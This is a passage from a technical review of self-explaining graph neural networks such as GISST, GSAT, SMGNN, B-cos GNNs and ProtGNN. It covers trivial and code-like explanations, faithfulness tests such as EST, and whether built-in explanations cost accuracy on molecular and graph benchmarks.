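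The tests above don't measure whether such explanations help people. Christiansen and colleagues, GraphOracle's designers, and Proszewska and Siddharth all score explanations by computer, and Zhang and colleagues support ProtGNN's explanations with worked examples. None of them asked chemists to use a model's prototypes to predict what it would do or to spot its mistakes. Christiansen and colleagues say the interpretability of the prototypes themselves is an open problem, shared by image classifiers, that needs its own investigation.

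## Do built-in designs without prototypes explain themselves better?

Prototype networks can go wrong when the vectors the model compares are turned into the drawing a chemist sees. A subgraph-selecting network avoids that step. Its selector scores every edge or node of the input, and its classifier predicts from the high-scoring part alone. If the classifier never receives the rest of the molecule, the selected atoms ought to contain the reason for the prediction. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows several ways this reasoning fails. Some newer designs drop selection and compute the output as an exact sum of contributions from the input.

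### GISST: a price on every edge

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, introduced GISST, which learns one importance value for each node feature and a score between 0 and 1 for each edge:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(b\cdot[\,x_i\odot q;\; x_j\odot q\,]\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the raw features of the two end nodes, *q* is the list of feature importances shared by all nodes, and *b* is a list of learned weights. GISST multiplies every edge and every feature by its score and passes the result to an ordinary GNN. The training loss is the classification loss plus a penalty that grows with the total of the scores and another that pushes each score towards 0 or 1.

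GISST uses much the same penalties as GNNExplainer, but applies them during training instead of afterward, so the GNN's weights adapt to the reduced graph.

The edge score depends only on the raw features of two atoms. If those features record just the element, all six ring bonds in the chlorinated example molecule get the same score as a carbon–carbon bond in a chain. The selector therefore cannot pick out a shape. To explain a single prediction, Lin and colleagues calculate how sensitive the loss is to each edge score, so the explanation comes from a gradient and not from the scores themselves.

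On four synthetic data sets with planted shapes, an average of 77% of the edges in GISST's explanations belonged to the shape, compared with 73% for plain gradients, 57% for GNNExplainer and 53% for the attention weights of a GAT. Lin and colleagues did not tune GNNExplainer. Agreement with a planted shape also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Christiansen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of self-explaining networks and found limitations both in the networks and in the scores used to measure it.

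### GSAT: noise in place of a size limit

A penalty on size assumes that the true reason is small, which may be wrong. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give the example of solubility in water, where the groups that lower it range from a single chlorine to a system of ten carbons. Their network, GSAT, limits information instead, using a principle called the information bottleneck:

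$$\max_{G_S}\; \mathrm{MI}(G_S, Y) - \beta\,\mathrm{MI}(G_S, G)$$

The selected subgraph $G_S$ should contain as much information as possible about the label *Y* and as little as possible about the rest of the input *G*. The parameter β sets the trade-off between these two goals.

GSAT's selector runs a GNN over the whole graph and turns the embeddings of each edge's end nodes into a probability $p_{uv}$. During training, it keeps each edge at random with that probability, using a smoothed draw like PGExplainer's. The same GNN then processes the sampled graph and predicts the label. Mutual information is hard to calculate, so GSAT replaces the second term with an upper bound, which compares the selector's probabilities with a fixed probability *r* that ignores the graph:

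$$\text{Loss} = \mathrm{CrsEnt} + \beta\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left[p_{uv}\ln\frac{p_{uv}}{r} + (1-p_{uv})\ln\frac{1-p_{uv}}{1-r}\right]$$

The bracket is the cost of one edge, before multiplying by β:

| Probability of keeping the edge | Cost with *r* = 0.5 | Cost with *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

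An edge with probability *r* adds no penalty, because its presence in the sample gives no information about the graph. More reliable edges are penalised, so the network should use them only where the classifier needs them. Suppose the classifier recognises a nitro group only when all three of its bonds are in the sample. With every bond at 0.5, that happens 12.5% of the time. Raising the three bonds to 0.9 increases this to 73% and adds a penalty of 1.10β.

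The penalty for removing an edge with certainty is the same as for keeping it with certainty when *r* is 0.5, and larger when *r* is 0.7, the default. Irrelevant edges therefore end up with a probability of being kept near 0.7 rather than zero. A user who applied the usual cut-off of 0.5 would get almost the whole molecule, so Miao and colleagues rank the edges and take the top ones.

GSAT's developers argue that training the selector and classifier together also removes a fault of post-hoc methods, which test fragments on a network that has only seen whole graphs. In one experiment on mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations within the first five to ten passes through the data, while their training loss was still high. As the loss fell, the explanations got worse. On the same data, GSAT ranked an edge inside the known pattern above one outside it 99.6% of the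 time, against 61% for PGExplainer, whose score varied widely between runs. Replacing the random draws with fixed weights caused the largest drop in GSAT's explanation quality, which suggests that ordinary attention would not be enough.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the information bottleneck reaches its optimum when $G_S$ is the subgraph that determines the label. The proof also assumes that the label, apart from random noise, determines the subgraph. A mutagenic class with two possible causes, such as NO2 and NH2, violates this assumption.

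### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) worked out which explanations the losses of GISST and GSAT favour. They call a subgraph a trivial explanation if the classifier gives it the same label as the whole graph and no smaller subgraph gets that label. They proved that the loss is at its minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial, provided that the network always predicts correctly, its classifier also gives the true label for every fragment, and its selector gives only extreme scores (0 or 1 for GISST, *r* or 1 for GSAT).

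The proof starts from perfect accuracy, where the classification loss cannot fall any further and the penalty adds a fixed amount per selected edge. In GSAT this amount is β ln(1/*r*), or 0.69β when *r* = 0.5. The penalty is 2.08β for an explanation with three edges and 0.69β for one with a single edge, so if both keep the label, training favours the single edge. GSAT has no explicit limit on size, but under these conditions it favours small explanations, as GISST does.

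A small explanation can give very little information about the rule behind it. For example, one classifier might output yes if a graph has at least one edge, and another if no node is isolated. Both output yes for a single edge with its two end nodes, so whenever both output yes for a graph, such as a triangle, any one of its edges is a trivial explanation for either classifier. When both output no, the trivial explanation is any single node. A user who saw explanations only for graphs where the two classifiers agree could never tell which one was in use.

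For the first rule, the edge is a sufficient explanation, because the graph still has an edge whatever else changes. But deleting it from the triangle leaves two other edges, so the answer stays yes and the edge scores zero on necessity. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the sufficiency and necessity scores, so it is also zero.

For the second rule, even sufficiency fails. Removing the other two edges but keeping the third node isolates that node and changes the answer to no. A stricter kind of explanation, called a prime implicant in logic, exposes the difference. It must keep the label whichever other parts of the original graph are added back, and no smaller part of it may have the same property.

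| Rule | Trivial explanation of the triangle | Prime implicant |
|---|---|---|
| some edge exists | any one edge | any one edge |
| no node is isolated | any one edge | any two edges |

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation coincide for positive predictions when the rule only requires some pattern to be present, such as "the molecule contains a nitro group." In this example, the smallest subgraph that keeps the label is the nitro group itself, which is enough for the prediction whatever surrounds it. This is good news for subgraph-selecting networks, because many chemical tasks plausibly depend on a motif.

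The guarantee does not extend to molecules that lack the group. A single atom contains no nitro group either, so one arbitrary atom is a trivial explanation for "harmless". Likewise, in BAMultiShapes, a graph with all three shapes is in class 0, but so is a graph with one node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation scores above zero on necessity only if it overlaps every prime implicant. In the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, each group is a prime implicant, so a selector that minimises size will show only one group, and its explanation will score zero on necessity.

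They do not recommend prime implicants as a replacement. A prime implicant that explains why no node in a graph is isolated has to touch every node, so it grows with the graph. Finding one can also require running the model on all possible subgraphs.

### A second channel for counting

To give the subgraph selector less to do, a dual-channel network (DC-GNN) combines an ordinary subgraph-selecting network with a simple model that ignores edges. The simple model adds up the features of all the nodes, multiplies the totals by learned weights and scales each result to between 0 and 1. A small network then combines the two channels, and its training encourages it to use only the inputs it needs.

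Azzolin and colleagues tested this on three synthetic tasks with known rules, using GSAT and SMGNN, a variant of GISST whose edge scores also depend on the surrounding structure. When the label was the more common of two node colours, the network relied on the counting channel, and switching that channel off reduced accuracy to chance (50%). When the label depended on a planted shape, the network relied on the subgraph channel. In the third task, positive graphs had to contain a ring and at least two red nodes, and the network used both channels. The counting channel's weights gave the expected rule of at least two red nodes, so the selector could highlight the ring.

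On real data, the networks used the subgraph channel for MUTAG and mostly used it for BBBP. On AIDS, another set of molecules, the GSAT version used only the counting channel, and a rule about the number of atoms is enough for a perfect score. Highlighting a substructure for that task would suggest chemistry that isn't needed to predict the labels.

With GISST as the selector, different training runs on the AIDS dataset and on a set of film reviews used different channels without losing accuracy. The task alone therefore doesn't determine which explanation a user gets.

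### Explanations that only carry a code

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations that are worse than trivial ones. A trivial explanation at least highlights a part that has the right label, whereas these highlight a part that has nothing to do with the label.

Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which are useless for prediction because they are always there. The selector receives the whole graph, so it can count the red and blue nodes itself and pass on only the violet node if there are more blue nodes, or only the green node otherwise. The classifier has learned that violet means positive and green means negative, so it gets every graph right.

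The explanation for the first graph is the violet node. The classifier used it, but only as a code for a decision the selector had already made by counting red and blue nodes, which don't appear in the explanation. Swapping the roles of green and violet in both the selector and the classifier would give an equally accurate network with opposite explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a network can reach the lowest possible loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs if the selector gives extreme scores and some set of nodes, one for each class, appears in every graph. No explanation can be smaller than a single violet node. A single blue node would be more informative but would incur the same size penalty, so the penalty does not steer training toward it.

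This also weakens the guarantee that Miao and colleagues offer. They prove that the best subgraph is one that determines the label and is determined by it. A selector that always picks violet for positive graphs and green for negative ones meets that condition. The information bottleneck measures how much information the selected part carries about the label, and a code like this carries all of it.

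Such explanations also appear in ordinary training. Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the colour graphs and on three real data sets: handwritten digits as graphs of image patches, MUTAG, and film reviews as graphs of words, with a comma and full stop added to each review. The third network, DIR, keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The table gives the percentage of explanations that a new test, EST, rejected. A dash means the network did not learn the task.

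| Network | Colour graphs | Digits | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 59.3 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 0.0 |
| SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 75.2 | 4.3 |
| DIR | 70.2 | – | – | 49.5 |

SMGNN and DIR highlighted green and violet nodes while classifying at least 98% of the colour graphs correctly. SMGNN highlighted background patches for the digits, and DIR highlighted punctuation and words such as "the" in the reviews. On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN picked out individual atoms that indicate little about the class. But GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN found emotional words in the reviews, so these models don't always fail this way.

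These rates come from settings that encourage small explanations. DIR, for example, kept 1% of the nodes in the colour graphs instead of the usual 50%. The rates show that the failure can happen without anyone intending it, but not how common it is with typical settings.

### Which measures catch them

Such explanations can also be planted on purpose by whoever trains the network, and Azzolin and colleagues used networks with planted explanations to test the measures of faithfulness. The right verdict is then known in advance. For each explanation, they made up to 50 altered graphs of the kind that the measure allows. A sufficiency measure rejects the explanation if any alteration outside it changes the predicted class. A necessity measure rejects it if any alteration of the explanation leaves the class unchanged. These are the percentages that each measure rejected for GSAT, with a dash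 where the explanation had no edges to remove:

| Measure | What it alters | Colour graphs | Digits | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ | deletes everything outside the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| RFid⁻ | deletes random edges outside it | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Suf | replaces the outside with part of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Fid⁺ | deletes the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
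| RFid⁺ | deletes random edges inside it | – | 61 | 61 | – |
| Nec | deletes a set number of edges inside it | – | 44 | 53 | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | alters both parts according to their scores | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 |
| EST | keeps the explanation and any part of the rest | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The colour graphs show why the older measures miss so much. RFid⁻ deletes edges, but the rule counts nodes, so the selector's choice doesn't change. Fid⁻ keeps only the explanation. If the explanation is the green node, the selector counts zero red and zero blue nodes and treats this as a tie, so it passes the green node on again and the prediction stays negative.

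EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, looks at everything in between:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R\,\subseteq\, G'\,\subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

*R* is the explanation, *f* is the whole network including its selector, and *d* is the size of the change in output. EST adds various parts of the original graph back to the explanation and records the largest change it finds. In the graph with six blue nodes and four red ones, a version that keeps the violet node but drops three blue nodes has more red nodes than blue. If EST tries this version, the predicted class changes and EST rejects the explanation. With unlimited tries, the predicted class would stay the same in every version only if the explanation contained a prime implicant.

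EST catches only about half of the bad explanations in the hardest cases because checking every possible version is impractical. A larger budget raised this to about 65%, while the other measures gained nothing or levelled off at about 17%. EST was not the best in every row of the full results. For DIR on the film reviews, it rejected 49% and Fid⁻ rejected 50%.

A measure that rejected every explanation would score perfectly on this test, so false alarms matter too. Because EST uses the worst case, one strange fragment can be enough for it to reject an accurate explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider trusting a false explanation worse than doubting a true one. In their other results, EST accepted nearly all of GSAT's explanations for the digits, which suggests that it doesn't reject indiscriminately.

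EST does not detect when an explanation includes too much. GSAT got a perfect result on the film reviews by presenting the entire sentence as the explanation, which left nothing to alter.

### Too many edges, and different ones the second time

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Tai and others (2025) traced redundancy, the presence of irrelevant edges in an explanation, to the way researchers choose the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on validation data, which can leave the penalty too weak to remove irrelevant edges. A single value also has to serve very different graphs. A penalty that is too strong risks producing the coded explanations just described. Accuracy can look good in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the right value.

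Explanation Ensemble, a remedy proposed in 2025, trains several copies of the network and uses their disagreement to identify unreliable edges. Using five copies adds about 400% to the computation.

A second paper by Tai and others, from 2026, reported that a network given its own explanation as input may produce a different one, dropping some edges and adding others. They call this self-inconsistency and relate it to faithfulness, since a network given a subgraph that holds all the evidence should select the same evidence again. To reduce the inconsistency, they trained the network further with an extra term that penalises differences between the two explanations. But consistency does not prove that an explanation is good, because in the colour example a selector that receives only the green node will choose it again.

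Tai and colleagues then looked for the cause. The selector computes each edge's score from node embeddings, which include information from neighbouring nodes, so reweighting the edges in the first explanation changes the scores. On BA-2Motifs, however, the edges of the planted shape kept nearly the same scores in the second pass, and mostly the scores of a subset of the other edges changed. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns stable high scores for some edges and stable low scores for others, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings.

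One experiment tested this idea with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs by measuring whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did. With a weak penalty, the link between these changes was stronger for unimportant edges, as expected. With the strongest penalty, even the edges of the planted shape became unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. The experiment covered only one network and one synthetic data set, and the idea of firm and loose edges remains a hypothesis.

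Their own remedy, Self-Denoising, needs no further training of the selector. It runs the selector a second time and lowers the score of each edge that moved:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

The two scores of an edge are $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a ring bond scores 0.85 and then 0.45, while a bond in the nitro group scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η = 1, the correction lowers the ring bond's score to 0.51 and the nitro bond's to 0.78, so the nitro bond now ranks higher. The same happens for any η above about 0.15.

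Across four networks and four data sets, the correction improved agreement with the known explanation in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4–6% to the computation. The effect on faithfulness was mixed. For a GAT on Mutagenicity, Fid⁻ worsened from 0.4% to 1.2%. Self-Denoising also makes the built-in explanation partly post-hoc, because the network did not use the corrected scores for its original prediction. Tai and colleagues offer a version that avoids this by briefly retraining the classifier and predicting from the corrected scores, but that is a slightly different model.

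### B-cos networks: an output that adds up

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) removes the selector. The network uses every atom to make its prediction, and its output can be divided exactly among the atoms.

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a list of weights *w* and then applies a function such as ReLU. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$) and computes

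$$f(x) = \lVert x\rVert\;|c|^{B}\;\mathrm{sgn}(c), \qquad c = \cos(x, \hat w)$$

The cosine *c* is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 when the two are at right angles. With *B* = 1 the unit is linear. With larger values it responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights, so it needs no ReLU. The same formula can also take the form

$$f(x) = w(x)\cdot x, \qquad w(x) = |c|^{B-1}\,\hat w$$

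in which the output is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input. Groß and colleagues call this dynamic linearity, and they prove that it survives stacking layers and adding up messages from neighbours. It therefore holds for a whole GIN built from such units.

The middle carbon of ethanol illustrates the division. A GIN layer adds this atom's features to those of its two neighbours, which gives (2, 1) for two carbons and one oxygen. If the unit has weights (0.8, 0.6) and *B* = 2, the weighted sum is 2.2, the length of the input is 2.24 and the cosine is 0.98, so the output is 2.16. The input-dependent weights are (0.79, 0.59). Each carbon therefore contributes 0.79 and the oxygen 0.59, and these contributions add up to the output, up to rounding.

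The full network does the same across all its layers, and one forward and one backward pass give the contribution of every feature of every atom. The explanation subgraph consists of the atoms with the highest total contributions.

Groß and colleagues took as many top-ranked nodes as the known pattern contains and compared them with the pattern. They used the same overlap measure as in GraphXAI, where 1 is a perfect match.

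| Method | BA-2Motifs | Benzene rings with two halogens | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos network | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients on a GIN | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GNNExplainer on a GIN | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Higher values of *B* improved agreement further, although accuracy on real data was best near *B* = 2. Groß and colleagues retrained GSAT and could not reproduce its published accuracy on every data set, so the comparison may understate GSAT's performance. They acknowledge that the scores measure plausibility. They did not test faithfulness, which they say the construction guarantees.

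### What an exact sum leaves unexplained

The contributions are guaranteed to add up to the output, but many other divisions would also add up. If a model multiplies two inputs and gets 2 × 3 = 6, someone could credit all 6 to either input or 3 to each. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also produce exact totals for black-box models. Groß and colleagues point out that networks with ReLU units also have an input-dependent linear form. In their view, B-cos networks differ because their weights line up with the inputs, so a large weight shows what the network has learned to respond to. Exact totals alone do not establish that a division is meaningful, but this alignment is a reason to think so.

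An atom's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. In the ethanol calculation, the oxygen contributes 0.59 to the output of 2.16, but removing it changes the input to (2, 0) and lowers the output by 0.88, to 1.28. The drop is larger than 0.59 because the oxygen also raises the weights applied to the carbons, whose contributions fall from 0.79 to 0.64 each without it. A chemist who wants to know what would happen with a different atom in that position still has to change it and run the model again.

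The sum also leaves out bonds, which affect only the weights on the atoms and their features. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms in different arrangements, so any difference between their predictions comes from the bonds, but the explanation would show it as different contributions from the carbons and oxygen. B-cos networks can use bond types, but Groß and colleagues leave contributions for bond types to future work. The method also currently works only in networks that add up messages, not in those that use attention, averages or maxima.

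The weights change with every input, so an exact explanation of one molecule doesn't show how the model will treat the next one. Additive models, by contrast, pass each feature through its own learned function and add up the results, so plots of these functions describe the whole model. *The Interpretable and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2024) applies this idea to graphs with a network that models each feature independently.

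The colour graphs suit a simple additive model well. It could give +1 to each blue node, −1 to each red one and 0 to green and violet, and predict "positive" when the total is above zero. Its explanation would be the actual rule, which no highlighted subgraph could express.

Keeping the features separate limits what such a model can represent. Suppose a graph is positive only when it has equal numbers of red and blue nodes. A model that adds a fixed amount for each node, depending on its colour, and applies one threshold cannot learn this rule. The scores of a graph with one node of each colour and a graph with two of each add up to the same total as the scores of a graph with one red and two blue nodes and a graph with two red and one blue. The first two scores would have to be on the opposite side of the threshold from the last two, which is impossible if the totals are equal. A network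 that mixes features can learn the rule, but its explanation then has to describe how the features combine.

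## How much accuracy do built-in explanations cost?

Many researchers expect GNNs with built-in explanations to be less accurate than black-box ones. Groß and colleagues, who adapted B-cos networks to graphs, write that built-in interpretability typically lowers accuracy somewhat. Rudin disputes that there has to be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

The case for a cost starts from information. With two classes, ProtGNN's final layer receives ten similarity scores, while the final layer of an ordinary GNN could use all 128 numbers of the graph embedding. A subgraph-selecting network passes on only part of the molecule. If $T(G)$ stands for whatever the last stage receives, the best accuracy anyone can reach from $T(G)$ is at most the best accuracy from the whole graph *G*:

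$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y\mid T(G))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y\mid G)\big]$$

$P(y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability of class *y* given the information in place of the dot, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all graphs. Suppose a quarter of all molecules contain only a nitro group, a quarter contain only chlorine, a quarter contain both and a quarter contain neither. If only nitro groups cause mutations, a model that checks only for them loses no accuracy. If either nitro groups or chlorine can cause mutations, the model is right about every molecule with a nitro group and about half of the others, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

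The inequality therefore allows for a loss of accuracy but doesn't imply one. It also applies to the best possible classifier, and a GNN trained on 150 molecules is probably far from that. With so little data, a model with fewer ways to fit the training set may do better on new molecules.

Rudin argues, mostly on empirical grounds, that it is a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. People who understand a model's reasoning can also, she says, find and fix errors in their data, which makes the next version more accurate. Her main examples use features such as age and number of past offences. A molecule described only by its atoms and bonds is closer to an image than to this kind of data, so her experience may not carry over to GNNs.

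### ProtGNN against its own backbones

Zhang and colleagues compared ProtGNN and ProtGNN+ with the plain GNNs they are built on. They trained each model three times on random splits of the data, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Besides MUTAG and BBBP, they used sentences labelled by sentiment (Graph-SST2), tweets in three classes (Graph-Twitter), and BA-Shape, a single synthetic graph in which the task is to find each node's position in a planted house. These are the mean accuracies in percent, with standard deviations:

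| Data set | Backbone | Plain GNN | ProtGNN | ProtGNN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GCN | 73.3 ± 5.8 | 76.7 ± 6.4 | 73.3 ± 2.9 |
| MUTAG | GIN | 93.3 ± 2.9 | 90.7 ± 3.2 | 91.7 ± 2.9 |
| MUTAG | GAT | 75.0 ± 5.0 | 78.3 ± 4.2 | 81.7 ± 2.9 |
| BBBP | GCN | 84.6 ± 3.4 | 89.4 ± 4.1 | 88.0 ± 4.6 |
| BBBP | GIN | 86.2 ± 1.1 | 86.5 ± 1.6 | 85.9 ± 4.0 |
| BBBP | GAT | 83.0 ± 2.6 | 85.9 ± 2.5 | 85.5 ± 0.8 |
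| Graph-SST2 | GCN | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 89.9 ± 2.4 | 89.0 ± 3.0 |
| Graph-SST2 | GIN | 92.2 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 92.3 ± 0.4 |
| Graph-SST2 | GAT | 88.1 ± 0.8 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 88.7 ± 0.9 |
| Graph-Twitter | GCN | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 68.9 ± 5.9 | 66.1 ± 6.5 |
| Graph-Twitter | GIN | 66.2 ± 1.3 | 75.2 ± 2.8 | 76.5 ± 3.4 |
| Graph-Twitter | GAT | 69.6 ± 6.5 | 64.8 ± 4.0 | 66.4 ± 3.3 |
| BA-Shape | GCN | 91.9 ± 1.7 | 95.7 ± 1.4 | 94.3 ± 3.7 |
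| BA-Shape | GIN | 92.9 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.3 | 95.5 ± 2.4 |
| BA-Shape | GAT | 92.9 ± 1.2 | 93.4 ± 3.4 | 93.2 ± 2.0 |

ProtGNN's mean accuracy is higher than the plain GNN's in 12 of the 15 pairs and lower in three, and averages 1.7 points higher across all 15. ProtGNN+ is higher in nine pairs, lower in five and tied in one. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their models perform about as well as the originals.

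### What three runs can show

A MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules, so each one changes accuracy by about five points. The MUTAG results for the plain GNNs and ProtGNN+ are consistent with test sets of 20. Three runs with 14, 14 and 16 correct answers would give the plain GCN's 73.3 ± 5.8, and runs with 14, 15 and 15 would give ProtGNN+'s 73.3 ± 2.9. If so, the 1.6-point gap between the plain GIN and ProtGNN+ is a difference of one correct answer across three runs. ProtGNN's 90.7 can't be the average of three runs on 20 molecules, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested it on sets of a different size.

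Chance alone produces larger gaps than these. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its average accuracy over three test sets of 19 molecules each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7.5 points if they are tested on different molecules.

Most of the gaps are not statistically significant given the spread between runs. For BBBP with a GCN, the gap is 4.8 points and its standard error is $\sqrt{(3.4^2+4.1^2)/3}$, or 3.1, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors. With three runs on each side, the usual 5% significance threshold is 2.8 standard errors. Only three of the 15 gaps reach it, all in favour of ProtGNN: GIN on Graph-Twitter (5.1) and, narrowly, GCN and GIN on BA-Shape (3.0 and 2.9).

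If ProtGNN and the plain GNN were equally likely to win each comparison, ProtGNN would win at least 12 of 15 about 2% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because three backbones share each data set. Zhang and colleagues also chose their settings from earlier work or by grid search, which would favour ProtGNN if the plain GNNs did not get an equally careful search.

The Graph-SST2 rows are the most reliable because that dataset has 70,042 graphs, about 7,000 of them in each test set. The gaps range from −0.2 to +1.0 points, so prototypes made little difference to average accuracy. They may have made training less predictable, though. With a GCN backbone, the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 2.4 points, which is too large to come from the choice of test sentences.

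### The other designs

Designers have more reason to tune their own model than its rivals, so the next table separates models tested by their own designers from models that other researchers retrained. It includes one new design, *SES*. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), who designed it, go further than Rudin and argue that good explanations can make a GNN more accurate. *SES* trains a GNN together with a small network that gives a weight to each link and each node feature. In a second phase, it uses those weights to pull each node's embedding towards its most important neighbours and away from nodes outside its neighbourhood.

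Scores are accuracies in percent unless marked otherwise. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Data set | Tested by (runs) | Black box | Designers' own models | Other people's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nodes* | | | | |
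| Cora | Dai and Wang (5) | GCN 80.8 | PxGNN 82.0, SE-GNN 80.3 | ProtGNN 75.2 |
| Cora | Huang and colleagues (several) | GCN 86.8 | SES 90.6 | SE-GNN 84.4, ProtGNN 82.0 |
| Pubmed | Dai and Wang (5) | GCN 78.4 | PxGNN 79.5, SE-GNN 79.2 | ProtGNN 75.3 |
| CiteSeer | Huang and colleagues (several) | GCN 75.5 | SES 78.5 | SE-GNN 76.1, ProtGNN 73.4 |
| PolBlogs | Huang and colleagues (several) | GCN 93.9 | SES 97.9 | ProtGNN 88.8 |
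| Coauthor CS | Huang and colleagues (several) | GCN 90.1 | SES 94.5 | ProtGNN 84.3 |
| PATTERN (F1) | Groß and colleagues (5) | GIN 69 | B-cos 69 | GSAT 43 |
| *Graphs* | | | | |
| MUTAG | Dai and Wang (5) | GCN 86.4 | PxGNN 87.1 | ProtGNN 84.6 |
| MUTAG | Azzolin and colleagues (10) | GIN 81 | SMGNN 79, two-channel SMGNN 80 | GISST 78, GSAT 79 |
| Graph-SST2 | Dai and Wang (5) | GCN 87.2 | PxGNN 87.6 | ProtGNN 86.5 |
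| Graph-SST2 | Azzolin and colleagues (10) | GIN 88 | SMGNN 86, two-channel SMGNN 87 | GISST 85, GSAT 86 |
| BBBP (AUC) | Azzolin and colleagues (10) | GIN 68 | SMGNN 66, two-channel SMGNN 65 | GISST 66, GSAT 66 |
| AIDS (F1) | Azzolin and colleagues (10) | GIN 96 | SMGNN 97, two-channel SMGNN 99 | GISST 97, GSAT 97 |
| Digits | Azzolin and colleagues (10) | GIN 92 | SMGNN 92, two-channel SMGNN 93 | GISST 91, GSAT 94 |
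| Digits (F1) | Groß and colleagues (5) | GIN 86 | B-cos 93 | GSAT 89 |
| NCI1 (F1) | Groß and colleagues (5) | GIN 80 | B-cos 72 | GSAT 78 |
| MolHIV (F1) | Groß and colleagues (5) | GIN 79 | B-cos 73 | GSAT 75 |

Pubmed and CiteSeer are citation networks like Cora. PolBlogs links 1,490 political blogs, and Coauthor CS links 18,333 researchers who have written papers together. NCI1 and MolHIV are collections of molecules tested against lung cancer cells and HIV, respectively.

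Models with built-in explanations beat the black box in 13 of 24 comparisons when their designers tested them, tied in two and lost in nine. When other people retrained such models, the models won only five of 24 comparisons. Most of these losses are small, typically two to five points, but ProtGNN did worse than a plain GCN in all eight of its retests. The difference between the designers' results and the retests is what one would expect if tuning matters.

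### Why the same model gets different scores

Retests of ProtGNN conflict with its original results mainly on node classification. Zhang and colleagues tested node classification only on BA-Shape, where ProtGNN gained accuracy. On the five real networks in the table, it lost 2 to 6 points. Dai and Wang describe ProtGNN as designed for graph classification and extended it to citation networks themselves, so some of the loss may come from their version. Huang and colleagues suggest that a prototype near the boundary of a cluster of nodes is harder to tell apart than a prototype based on a subgraph. In Dai and Wang's retest on whole graphs, ProtGNN lost 1.8 points on MUTAG and 0.7 on Graph-SST2, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

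The splits also differ. The standard Cora split has 140 labelled papers for training, while Huang and colleagues trained on 60% of the 2,708 papers, or about 1,600. The larger training set probably explains most of the difference between their plain GCN (86.8) and Dai and Wang's (80.8). ProtGNN was about 5 points behind the GCN on both splits, so its loss on Cora doesn't depend on the split.

On MUTAG, reported accuracies for the same type of black box differ by 12 or 13 points, far more than any built-in design lost on that data set. Zhang and colleagues' GCN reached 73.3% and Dai and Wang's reached 86.4%. The three available scores for a GIN are 93.3%, 87.1% and 81%. A comparison can therefore hide a real loss of accuracy if the baseline is weak, or suggest a loss that doesn't exist if the baseline is strong.

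The test sets for these MUTAG results probably also differed in size. Dai and Wang report standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points over five runs. With 19 test molecules, the smallest nonzero standard deviation over five runs is 2.1 points, so they must have used a larger test set. Azzolin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2 points over ten random splits, but with 19 molecules chance alone would give about 9. They may have used the larger Mutagenicity data set, which some papers call MUTAG.

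On BBBP, ProtGNN's accuracies of 85% to 89% can't be compared directly with the AUCs of 65 to 68 in the table. When one class is common, a model can get high accuracy by always guessing that class, which AUC doesn't reward.

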